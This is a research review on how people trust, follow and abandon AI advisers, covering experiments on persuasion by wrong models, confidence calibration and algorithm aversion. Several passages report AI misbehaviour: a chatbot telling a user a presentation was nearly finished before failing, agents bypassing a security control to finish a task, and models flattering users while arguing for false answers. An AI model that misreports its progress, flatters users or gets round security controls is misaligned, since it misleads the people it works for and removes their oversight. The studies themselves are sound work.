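Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss puzzles in physics, logic and probability with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. They then had five short text conversations, each about one of these questions. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, so the researchers could measure how readily people still followed it.

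In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them switched to the model's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. The second experiment was the same except that participants never learned the right answers. The three rates were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so a model that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

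These final conversations were about questions the participants had been very unsure of. The third experiment used a question that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. With feedback, people followed the previously helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

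The fourth experiment, in which participants always received feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants followed the model 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. A perfect record increased reliance on the model much more than reliance on humans, perhaps because the human advisers often gave poor reasons even for right answers.

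These results show that people can tell good advisers from bad ones if someone tells them how the advice turned out. The third experiment shows that telling good answers from bad ones is a different ability. In its last conversation, the model argued for a wrong answer whatever its record. The people who followed the helpful model 67% of the time had correctly learned that it was reliable, so they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This may have been reasonable, since an adviser with a perfect record deserves some deference and the researchers had made the record misleading on purpose.

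To test whether people could judge the answers themselves, Jones and colleagues combined conversations in which the record gave no clue to whether the current advice was right. People who disagreed with a language model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. Treating "followed" as a high rating and "did not follow" as a low one gives a rough AUC of 0.5 + (0.81 − 0.71)/2 = 0.55. This isn't strictly comparable with the 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found, because a yes-or-no choice holds less information than a rating out of 100, but it gives no sign that people had become much better at judging answers.

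Right answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point over wrong ones among people who had initially been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. The advantage was larger for the confident group mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade otherwise. When the model stated an answer without arguing for it, right answers had no advantage. So conversation can help people spot a wrong answer, but mostly people who already know a good deal about the question, who are also the least likely to ask an AI.

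Some features of these experiments limit what they show about ordinary use. The models were instructed to argue for false answers, which may leave different clues from ordinary mistakes. Participants earned nothing extra for being right. Part of the advantage may have come from the models conceding, which they did in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer but in only 1 of 1,467 when defending a true one. Without the concessions, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

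In the experiments without feedback, people initially resisted the model arguing for false answers more than the one arguing for true answers. This lasted for the first four conversations. In the third experiment, they followed false arguments 48% of the time and true ones 81% of the time. Yet by the fifth conversation, they followed both models about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer to a question but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

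### Learning what an AI's confidence means

If an AI displays its confidence, users can learn from experience how that confidence relates to its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people do this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the displayed confidence was the only clue. Each person saw 50 judgements, and the AI was right half the time.

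Four groups each saw a different relationship between the AI's confidence and whether it was right. In the standard group, a confidence of 50% best separated right judgements from wrong ones. The overconfident AI gave higher figures, which raised that threshold to 75%, and the underconfident AI gave lower ones, which reduced it to 25%. The last group saw a reversed scale, where low confidence went with right answers.

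| Displayed confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who saw confidence that was too high or too low did as well as those who saw standard confidence. People who saw reversed confidence had much more difficulty, and 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

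Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far a person trusts the AI regardless of the confidence it displays. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the person's belief changes when the displayed confidence changes. The two combine on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of displayed confidence

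A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. A negative *w* means the person reads high confidence as a sign of error. Participants started with an average *b* of about 0.60 and *w* of about 0.69, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it displayed 50% confidence.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with what they believed, and the difference is the prediction error. Baseline trust changes by this error times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the error times the log-odds of the displayed confidence, times a separate learning rate. In the model, both learning rates can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

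Suppose the overconfident AI displays 60% and turns out to be wrong. A person with the average starting values had given it about a 71% chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.71. In this group, the rate for baseline trust after a wrong answer was 0.46, so *b* falls by about 0.33. Sensitivity hardly changes. The next time the AI displays 60%, the person gives it a 63% chance of being right. After 50 trials, with *b* at −1.9 and *w* at about 2.8, the person gives it only about a 32% chance when it displays 60%, but about a 99% chance when it displays 90%.

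People changed their baseline trust more after whichever outcome showed that the AI's confidence was off, rather than always reacting more to errors. With the overconfident AI, their learning rate was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it was higher after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14).

Li and Steyvers interpret the learning rates for sensitivity in the same way, but that evidence is weaker. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. The wrong answers in this group came with confidence near 50%, where the log-odds are near zero, so an error could barely change sensitivity at any learning rate. The rate of 0.04 after right answers in the underconfident group has the same problem.

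In this experiment, people learned to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. But they had a clear signal, found out the truth after every trial, and had nothing else to attend to. A person who asks a chatbot for a date or a diagnosis often has none of these advantages.

### What experienced players go by

Outside such experiments, people have to judge answers from whatever clues they can find. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced competitors played with 16 AI systems that other people had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions relevant here, the human players first agreed on an answer. Then they saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions.

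The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, an AI picked at random was right 59.4%, and the final answers were right 81.7%. A team that always picked the better of its two AIs' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the players were adding knowledge of their own.

Gor and colleagues report very low error rates. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Teams that were wrong failed to take a right answer from an AI 3.9% of the time. The paper describes this second figure as a share of "help opportunities" in one place and of wrong first answers in another. The paper's other figures fit the second description better. Teams took up a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, so they missed 5.6% of real opportunities. An AI had the right answer in about two-thirds of the cases where the team was wrong, so the missed opportunities come to a little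 under 4% of wrong first answers.

Much of the success in these rates required no discrimination, although they look far better than an AUC of 0.59. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or were not confident in the one they had, and in those cases they accepted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. A player without a better answer loses nothing by accepting the AI's, and if it is right, the case counts as help used well.

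Players faced a harder test when the two AIs disagreed, because they had to judge which answer was right. Their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournaments. Confidence scores helped little, and players were right 52.3% of the time when they said they were going by them. Each system's builders had produced its scores in their own way, so an answer scored at 90% by one AI might be less reliable than an answer scored at 80% by another.

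One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. The most common were that the AIs agreed (54.8%) and that the players knew something relevant (35.0%). Players cited the explanation in 4.4% of cases and the confidence score in 2.2%.

Players may respond to features of an explanation without mentioning them, so Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices followed surface features more closely, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how similar its words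 were to the question's (63%). Only one feature, whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both.

The comparison probably exaggerates the players' mistake. A language model that rates how well an explanation addresses a question may be able to answer the question itself, and a player who can't answer it could not judge the explanation in the same way. The tournaments also can't show that quotations caused players to choose an answer, since explanations with quotations may have differed in other ways.

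Still, the pattern agrees with what Steyvers and colleagues found about length, and with the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected. In those conversations, the models used mathematics and scientific principles more often when they were defending a true answer, but people were not measurably more likely to accept arguments that used them. People were more likely to switch when the model flattered them in its first message, though that link is also only a correlation.

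### How much of the gap is the user's

Even a user who could see a model's confidence would miss some errors, because the confidence has an AUC of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* lists an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on facts about people's lives. These are older models, so the range may have changed.

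A calculation shows what such values mean for a user who reads the confidence perfectly. It assumes that half the answers are wrong and that, on a suitable scale, the confidence levels for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The user accepts answers with confidence above the best cutoff and rejects the rest.

| Signal | AUC | Answers sorted correctly at best |
| --- | --- | --- |
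| People's ratings of explanations | 0.59 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5's own confidence | 0.75 | 68% |
| Top of the published range | 0.85 | 77% |
| Artificial confidence in the dots experiment | Almost 1 | 97% |

Even someone who read GPT-3.5's confidence perfectly would have misjudged about a third of its answers. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study did so well partly because their AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than any real model's does on factual questions.

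Even when fewer answers are wrong, avoiding errors can mean losing many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* considers a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85 it would have to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches 0.95. The same calculation applies to a user who sees the model's confidence and ignores every answer below some cut-off.

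In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence scored about 0.75 out of a perfect 1 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and people scored about 0.59. The larger part of people's shortfall, from 1 to 0.75, is a limit of the models' confidence. The rest, from 0.75 to 0.59, is the discrimination gap, and it would be unfair to blame users for all of it, because participants saw only the explanation. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, they made a mistake only if the explanation contained clues that a perfect reasoner could have used, and nobody measured how many it contained. The results with matched wording suggest that people use the model's uncertainty when the text conveys it. Their preference for long explanations is clearer evidence of user error, since length did not indicate whether an answer was right.

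Users who know things the model doesn't can tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than they could by relying on its confidence. The trivia players did better than the best possible choice between their AIs' answers because they knew the subject. The model's confidence sets the limit for people who have only the AI to go on, as is usually the case when someone asks a question they can't answer.

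### Whether the three mechanisms explain it

As Biswas and colleagues describe them, under-reaction, overgeneralisation and anchoring on early impressions all concern a person's belief about how accurate the AI is. On one task at one moment, that belief is a single number. Someone who judged answers by that number alone would rate them all the same and score an AUC of 0.5. Correcting the number would therefore improve their calibration but not their discrimination.

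In Li and Steyvers's formula, too, raising or lowering baseline trust by the same amount for every answer moves all the ratings together and leaves their order unchanged. Discrimination depends on sensitivity and on how good the signal is. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also got no outcome feedback, so their poor discrimination can't have come from reacting too weakly to a record of successes and failures.

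*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether a general warning to be sceptical helps people classify images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice became less accurate partway through. People told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than people given neutral instructions. This suggests that a wrong overall belief about the AI is not the main problem, because being more suspicious of every answer does not show people which answers to doubt.

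Overgeneralisation is a more plausible explanation for poor discrimination when questions differ in kind. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the AI was right on 90% of picture questions and 30% of grammar questions. Suppose a user sees ten of each and rates every picture answer at 90 and every grammar answer at 30. The 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones form 96 pairs. In 63 of them a right picture answer outranks a wrong grammar answer, 30 are ties, and in 3 the wrong answer ranks higher. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (63 + 15)/96, or about 0.81. A user who overgeneralised and rated every answer at 60 would have an AUC of 0.5. Overgeneralisation could therefore greatly reduce discrimination between tasks. It cannot explain why people fail to tell right from wrong answers within one task, which is what most of the experiments above measured.

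Anchoring can affect single answers when people anchor on their own first answer rather than on an early impression of the AI. In the trivia tournaments, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but agreement between a team and an AI is usually a sign that their answer is right, and the figure covers only cases in which it was wrong. A team that sensibly sided with two matching answers against one every time would have a missed-help rate of 100% in these cases.

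People may also under-react when judging single answers. They can be slow to learn how well a clue indicates whether an answer is right, as distinct from how accurate the AI is overall. In Li and Steyvers's reversed group, people who never mastered the task had a learning rate for sensitivity of 0.015 after the AI's errors, compared with 0.50 for those who mastered it. The slow learners ended up treating the displayed confidence as meaningless, although it was an almost perfect guide to whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers did not compare them with a Bayesian benchmark, so how far they fell short of ideal learning is unknown.

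## When do people stop using an AI that has failed?

People who cannot tell which of an AI's answers are wrong can still decide not to rely on it. They may reject one answer and accept the next, use the AI less than before, stop using it, or never start. Researchers have called all of these "algorithm aversion", so two papers that use the term may have measured different behaviour.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, uses "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting a single piece of correct advice from a decision-support system. It reports a rate of about 45% in both groups, but the same people may well have accepted the system's next recommendation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured lowered use through people's bids to use an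 AI tool. They bid an average of 27 cents after watching it make one error in ten tasks, and 21 cents after watching it make five.

Antoniou (2025, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had produced each one. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This result is relevant to whether people would start using an algorithm, but not to what they do after it fails.

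Surveys of current use can group people who quit using an AI with people who never started. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Some of those firms may have tried algorithms and given up, while others may never have tried them. To observe quitting, researchers need people who were using an AI, saw it fail and then stayed away.

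### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues published the standard evidence on abandonment in 2015, from five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other details, and predicted, as a percentile, how well each applicant later did compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

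Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results. A third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all of the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

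In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how they paid people for accuracy. Studies 3a and 3b were online and used a different task, in which people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. They had ten practice rounds and one paid forecast. Study 4 repeated Study 1, except that people chose between the model and an earlier participant rather than between the model and themselves.

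The model was more accurate than people in every study. People made 15% to 29% more error on the business school task and 90% to 97% more on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The last column below shows how much lower the share choosing the model was among people who had seen both forecasters than among people who had not seen the model. These differences are estimates calculated from the paper's significance tests.

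| Study | Task | Average error, model | Average error, human | Drop in share choosing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Business school | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | About 40 points |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | About 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | About 15 points |
| 4 | Business school, another person's forecasts | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | About 23 points |

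Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only those people, the drop in the share who chose the model remained statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in Study 3a. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

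People earned less by relying on their own forecasts instead of the model's. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. In Study 3b, the figures were 49 cents and 30 cents.

Participants in these experiments, which are usually cited as evidence that people abandon algorithms, had watched the model but had not relied on it before deciding whether to use it. They also had to accept or refuse it for a whole round, while a real user can accept some answers and reject others, or stop for a week and come back. The results show that seeing a model's errors discourages people from adopting it. They are weaker evidence about how people react when they have used a system for months and then see it fail.

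### How well the result holds up

In 2021, Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b, an airline study, and found an effect of similar size to the original. The teaching page *Replication report resources* lists this as the paper's only published replication and gives the original effect as about 14 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues had already repeated their first airline study, increasing the number of participants from 410 to 1,036, because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. So the airline result has some support from outside the original team, but the 40-point effect from the business school laboratory may be unusually large.

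Antoniou found no aversion, which is compatible with these results. Her participants judged answers by who had produced them, and Dietvorst and colleagues also found that many people were willing to bet on a model they had not seen make a mistake. Irlenbusch concludes from his survey of economic experiments that people neither always distrust algorithms nor always defer to them.

Seeing errors is also only part of the reason people refuse to use a model. In Study 3b, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing errors accounts for this 8-point difference, but it cannot explain why 37% of those who had not seen the model perform still chose their own predictions.

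People may reject the model partly because they like to rely on their own judgement. Participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger in Study 4 than against themselves in Study 1, though this comparison is tentative because the experiments were separate. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

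People may react strongly to a machine's errors because they expect it to make none. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often credited algorithms with near-perfect performance and lost trust in them faster after errors, regardless of severity. This explanation also fits a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it err.

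Such an expectation could cause a large reaction even if people learn correctly from errors. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a tool never errs and a 30% chance that it is right only half the time. They expect it to be right 85% of the time. A single error rules out the first possibility, so their estimate falls to 50%. If someone else also starts at 85%, but their belief has a strength of 4 and allows for any level of accuracy, the same error lowers their estimate only to 68%. The first person applied Bayes' rule correctly but was mistaken to give so much weight to the possibility that the tool never errs.

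Dietvorst and colleagues asked people what they expected, and the answers were far too optimistic. The next table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen the model forecast. The true figures for Study 1 are derived from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| Estimate | Had seen neither | Had watched the model | True figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1: model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 18% |
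| Study 1: own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 33% | 14% |
| Study 3b: states the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Study 3b: states they would rank exactly themselves | 17 | 9 | 2 |

People expected the model to do well, though far from perfectly, and they also overrated themselves. After watching the model, they lowered their estimates of it towards the truth, but not far enough. This suggests that they did not over-react to its errors, although how much they should have lowered their estimates depends on how firmly they held them at first.

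In Study 1, people who watched the model lowered their estimate of its performance by 19 points and of their own by only 4, so they came to believe they were the better forecasters. In Study 3b, watching the model roughly halved both estimates, as if people had concluded that the task was hard for anyone, and they still expected the model to do better. In both studies, people gave these estimates after choosing a forecaster, so they may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

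The uneven reaction appears more consistently in the confidence ratings. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. In Study 1, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

Study 3a does not support the explanation that people abandon a model because it does worse than they expected. Participants who had watched the model gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11 on a scale where 3 is the midpoint between much worse and much better than expected. This is not a strong test, because seeing errors had only a small effect in that study.

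People may also react more strongly to a model's errors because they expect humans to learn from theirs. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people did improve, the stronger reaction would be reasonable, because the model would be more likely to repeat its error. But people showed no sign of improving in Study 1, where the average human error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid round.

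Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who propose that people have a taste for risk and accept humans' more variable forecasts, including some very bad ones, for a better chance of a very good one. The 2015 data offer little support for this explanation. In every group the researchers asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. In Study 2, some participants were paid according to their average error, which removes most of the reward for an occasional very good forecast. They were not significantly more likely to choose the model than those paid only for near hits.

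### Users who carried on

Chatbots often fail, but many people keep using them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants used at least one chatbot every day. They recorded short videos of three notable experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve had a second interview.

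Participants often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, which the researchers call a gain in agency. Even errors with serious consequences made little difference to how much these participants used AI. One business owner, called Rhonda in the paper, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She did not consider giving up the chatbot, because she credited it with much larger benefits, including help in leaving a religious cult.

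A medical student in the study received investment advice that contained an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, saying that trust "can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." His case fits the idea that expectations matter, since someone who expects errors is not disillusioned by one.

When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, a salesman called Teddy instead switched to DeepSeek, which solved it. He stopped using ChatGPT for that task but did not use AI any less. Someone who saw only a log of his ChatGPT use might think he had quit.

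The study could not measure how often errors drive users away, because Beacock and colleagues recruited current daily users, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad error. The participants also judged their own gains, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be illusory. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The interviews do show that some people stay after failures that would seem to justify leaving, and that the reasons they give have little to do with accuracy.

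One way to reconcile them with Dietvorst and colleagues' participants is to consider how well people can do the task without the AI. The forecasters could do the task themselves and thought they were about as good as the model, so a small loss of confidence in it was enough to change their choice. A person who asks a chatbot to do something they can hardly do alone has much less reason to stop using it. The ideal user described earlier, who is right 65% of the time alone, should stop delegating after one failure. With the same starting belief, a user who is right only 30% of the time alone should continue until the AI has failed seven times in a row. The puzzle conversations of Jones and colleagues fit this pattern, since most people who were very unsure of a question still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row.

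### Would people delegate to an AI agent again?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as changing a piece of software, so their failures can do more damage than a wrong answer. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each user read five short scenarios, one for each of five kinds of failure, giving 365 ratings. For each scenario, they said whether they had experienced that failure and how likely they were to delegate again, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

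Participants' willingness to delegate again depended on the kind of failure. It averaged 2.14 when an agent had bypassed a security control to get its work done, which was 0.90 lower than for the other failures. Participants also rated this failure as much more serious than most. An agent may therefore lose a user by doing something the user never allowed, even if it finishes the task correctly.

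People who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again than people who had only read about it. Their willingness was 0.87 points higher than that of readers who found the failure plausible and 0.98 points higher than that of readers who found it implausible. Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risky choices, which finds that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience.

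The agent users had both suffered failures and benefited from the agents' help, and many had found ways to cope. This may explain why they responded differently from the participants studied by Dietvorst and colleagues, who became less willing to use a model after seeing it err but had never benefited from it. One agent user described throwing away an agent's unwanted changes, redoing the work and checking every later change before accepting it. This user called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Measuring only whether people quit misses this extra supervision, which can take a lot of time. Another user complained on Reddit that watching over the agent took several times longer than doing the job alone.

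The way participants were recruited could also explain this result. The study recruited people who used agents often, which excluded those who had quit after a failure. The remaining users would be more forgiving even if experience had no effect. The ratings also record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do after losing a day's work.

Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. This limits how well the experiments can predict when people quit using an AI in daily life, because researchers usually show people every error, while real users see only the ones they catch. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors stay hidden.

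### How quitting hides the evidence

Bad luck at the start can be enough to make a person abandon a good AI, even if they don't expect perfection, dislike machines or misread the evidence. Someone who stops using an AI also stops seeing its answers, so they have no chance to correct a poor first impression. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold.

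Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time. The person starts with the same belief as before, that the AI is right 75% of the time, held with a strength of 4, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each question, they consider only who is more likely to get that question right. Once their estimate of the AI's accuracy falls below 65%, they answer for themselves and see no more of its answers.

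| Answers seen | Sequence that makes the person quit | Belief at that point | Chance of this | Total who have quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | None | – | 0 | 0.200 |
| 3 | Right, wrong, wrong | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.032 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Two right and two wrong, starting with a right one and ending with a wrong one | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.051 | 0.283 |

In the same calculation, 34% of people have quit by the tenth answer and 36% by the twentieth. Most of the quitting happens early because a belief based on few observations changes the most with each new one. Those who quit get an average of 15 fewer right answers per hundred later questions, and they can't learn this from their own experience.

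Too much trust in an AI corrects itself as long as people find out about its errors. If the AI were right only half the time, someone who began by believing in it would keep using it, keep seeing errors and eventually stop. But someone who trusts it too little stops using it, and so no longer sees results that could correct their opinion. A survey of former users would therefore find opinions of the AI that are too low on average, even if they had all reasoned correctly from what they saw.

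Considering later questions as well as the next one can be enough to keep a person from abandoning an AI too early. After a first failure, the person gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, compared with 65% if they answer alone, so trying it once more loses them 0.05 of a right answer on average. If the AI succeeds, their estimate rises to 67%, and using it would gain them about 0.017 of a right answer on each later question. Since they give success a 60% chance, the expected gain from trying again is about 0.01 per later question, which outweighs the loss if more than five remain. A person who uses an AI every day should therefore try it again after an early failure, while someone with only three questions to answer should not.

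Continuing to see the AI's answers also solves the problem. A person whose estimate of the AI's accuracy has dropped to 0.60 after one failure needs only one right answer to raise it to 0.67 and start delegating again. This AI gets the next question right four times out of five.

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the AI's answers even to questions they had kept for themselves. Nobody could get stuck with an unlucky first sample, so the experiment cannot measure how often this trap makes people quit. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw all the practice forecasts before they chose, so the trap cannot explain their refusal either.

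Under-reaction makes people less likely to quit a good AI after an unlucky start. Suppose that beliefs in the example above move only half as far at each step, roughly as Biswas and colleagues found. By the third answer, only 4% of people have quit, all of them after two failures in a row at the start. Among people who update correctly, 23% have quit by then.

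## Do people learn too slowly from an AI's record?

Psychologists identified under-reaction, which they called conservatism, long before anyone studied trust in AI. It is the first of the three causes that Biswas and colleagues propose for poor reliance.

The standard demonstration uses two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it one at a time, puts each chip back, and asks people how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same ratio. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%, but people usually give a lower figure.

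*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three experiments on the effect. The shortfall did not change with the starting probabilities or the amount of evidence. It was smaller when each piece of evidence was less informative, as a chip would be if the bags were 55% and 45% red. People also learned more when the researchers paid them according to their answers. Ward Edwards's 1968 chapter on conservatism became the classic reference, and Biswas and colleagues cite it.

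There are several possible causes. People may not process all the evidence they see, because doing so takes effort. They may also judge how well the evidence fits each possibility by imagining a few cases, and so small a sample supports only a cautious change in belief. Biswas and colleagues take this explanation, called noisy mental sampling, from a review by the economist Daniel Benjamin. People may also misjudge how informative the evidence is. Someone who treats the 70–30 bags as if they were 60–40 will put the red bag at 60% after one red chip, when the right answer is 70%. Finally, people may learn properly but report their beliefs too cautiously, as *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) proposes.

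These causes should produce different patterns. An inattentive person will often not update a belief at all, and at other times will update it fully. A person who misjudges the evidence will update every time, but by too little. If the problem is in how people report their beliefs, their stated beliefs will lag behind the evidence, but their decisions may not.

### Half the Bayesian step

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues was well suited to measuring conservatism because participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right. It produced 7,200 trials. Participants did the three tasks in random order. The researchers placed the AI's errors at random within each task but fixed their number, so the AI gave every participant the same number of right answers on that task.

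The researchers asked people what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and used the replies to estimate the strength of each belief. As explained earlier, replies 20 points apart imply a strength of 4. From this they calculated how far the belief should move after each of the ten answers under Bayes' rule, and fitted a straight line relating the actual changes to the calculated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as Bayes' rule requires, and a slope of 0 that they didn't respond at all.

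The slope was 0.52 (standard error 0.06), so the true value is probably between about 0.40 and 0.64. If Bayes' rule called for a drop of 15 points, the average drop was about 8.

Many people gave hypothetical replies that made no sense as a guide to strength. Some implied that a wrong answer would raise their opinion of the AI. The slope of 0.52 comes from the strictest rule for discarding such replies, which left 3,430 changes in belief. A more lenient rule left 5,670 and gave a slope of 0.47. Assuming a strength of 5, 10 or 20 for people without usable replies raised the number of changes to 6,560 and gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

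This design makes it less likely that people moved too little because they misjudged how much a single answer reveals about an AI. Someone who thinks an answer reveals little should give hypothetical replies that imply only a small change. The benchmark is calculated from those replies, so people who moved half as far as the benchmark moved half as far as their own replies implied. A misjudgment would affect the replies and the later changes alike, leaving the slope near 1. Inattention and cautious reporting could still lower the slope.

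### Most reports did not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same data behind the average of one half. The data fit a mix of full-sized changes and no change much better than a pattern in which everybody moves half as far as they should. People gave exactly the same number as before after 67.3% of the trials, and the number moved by less than five points in 76.4% of trials.

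The researchers then recalculated the slope for smaller and smaller parts of the data:

| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports with a usable benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the tasks that "no change" described best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Tasks in which the person moved at least twice | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
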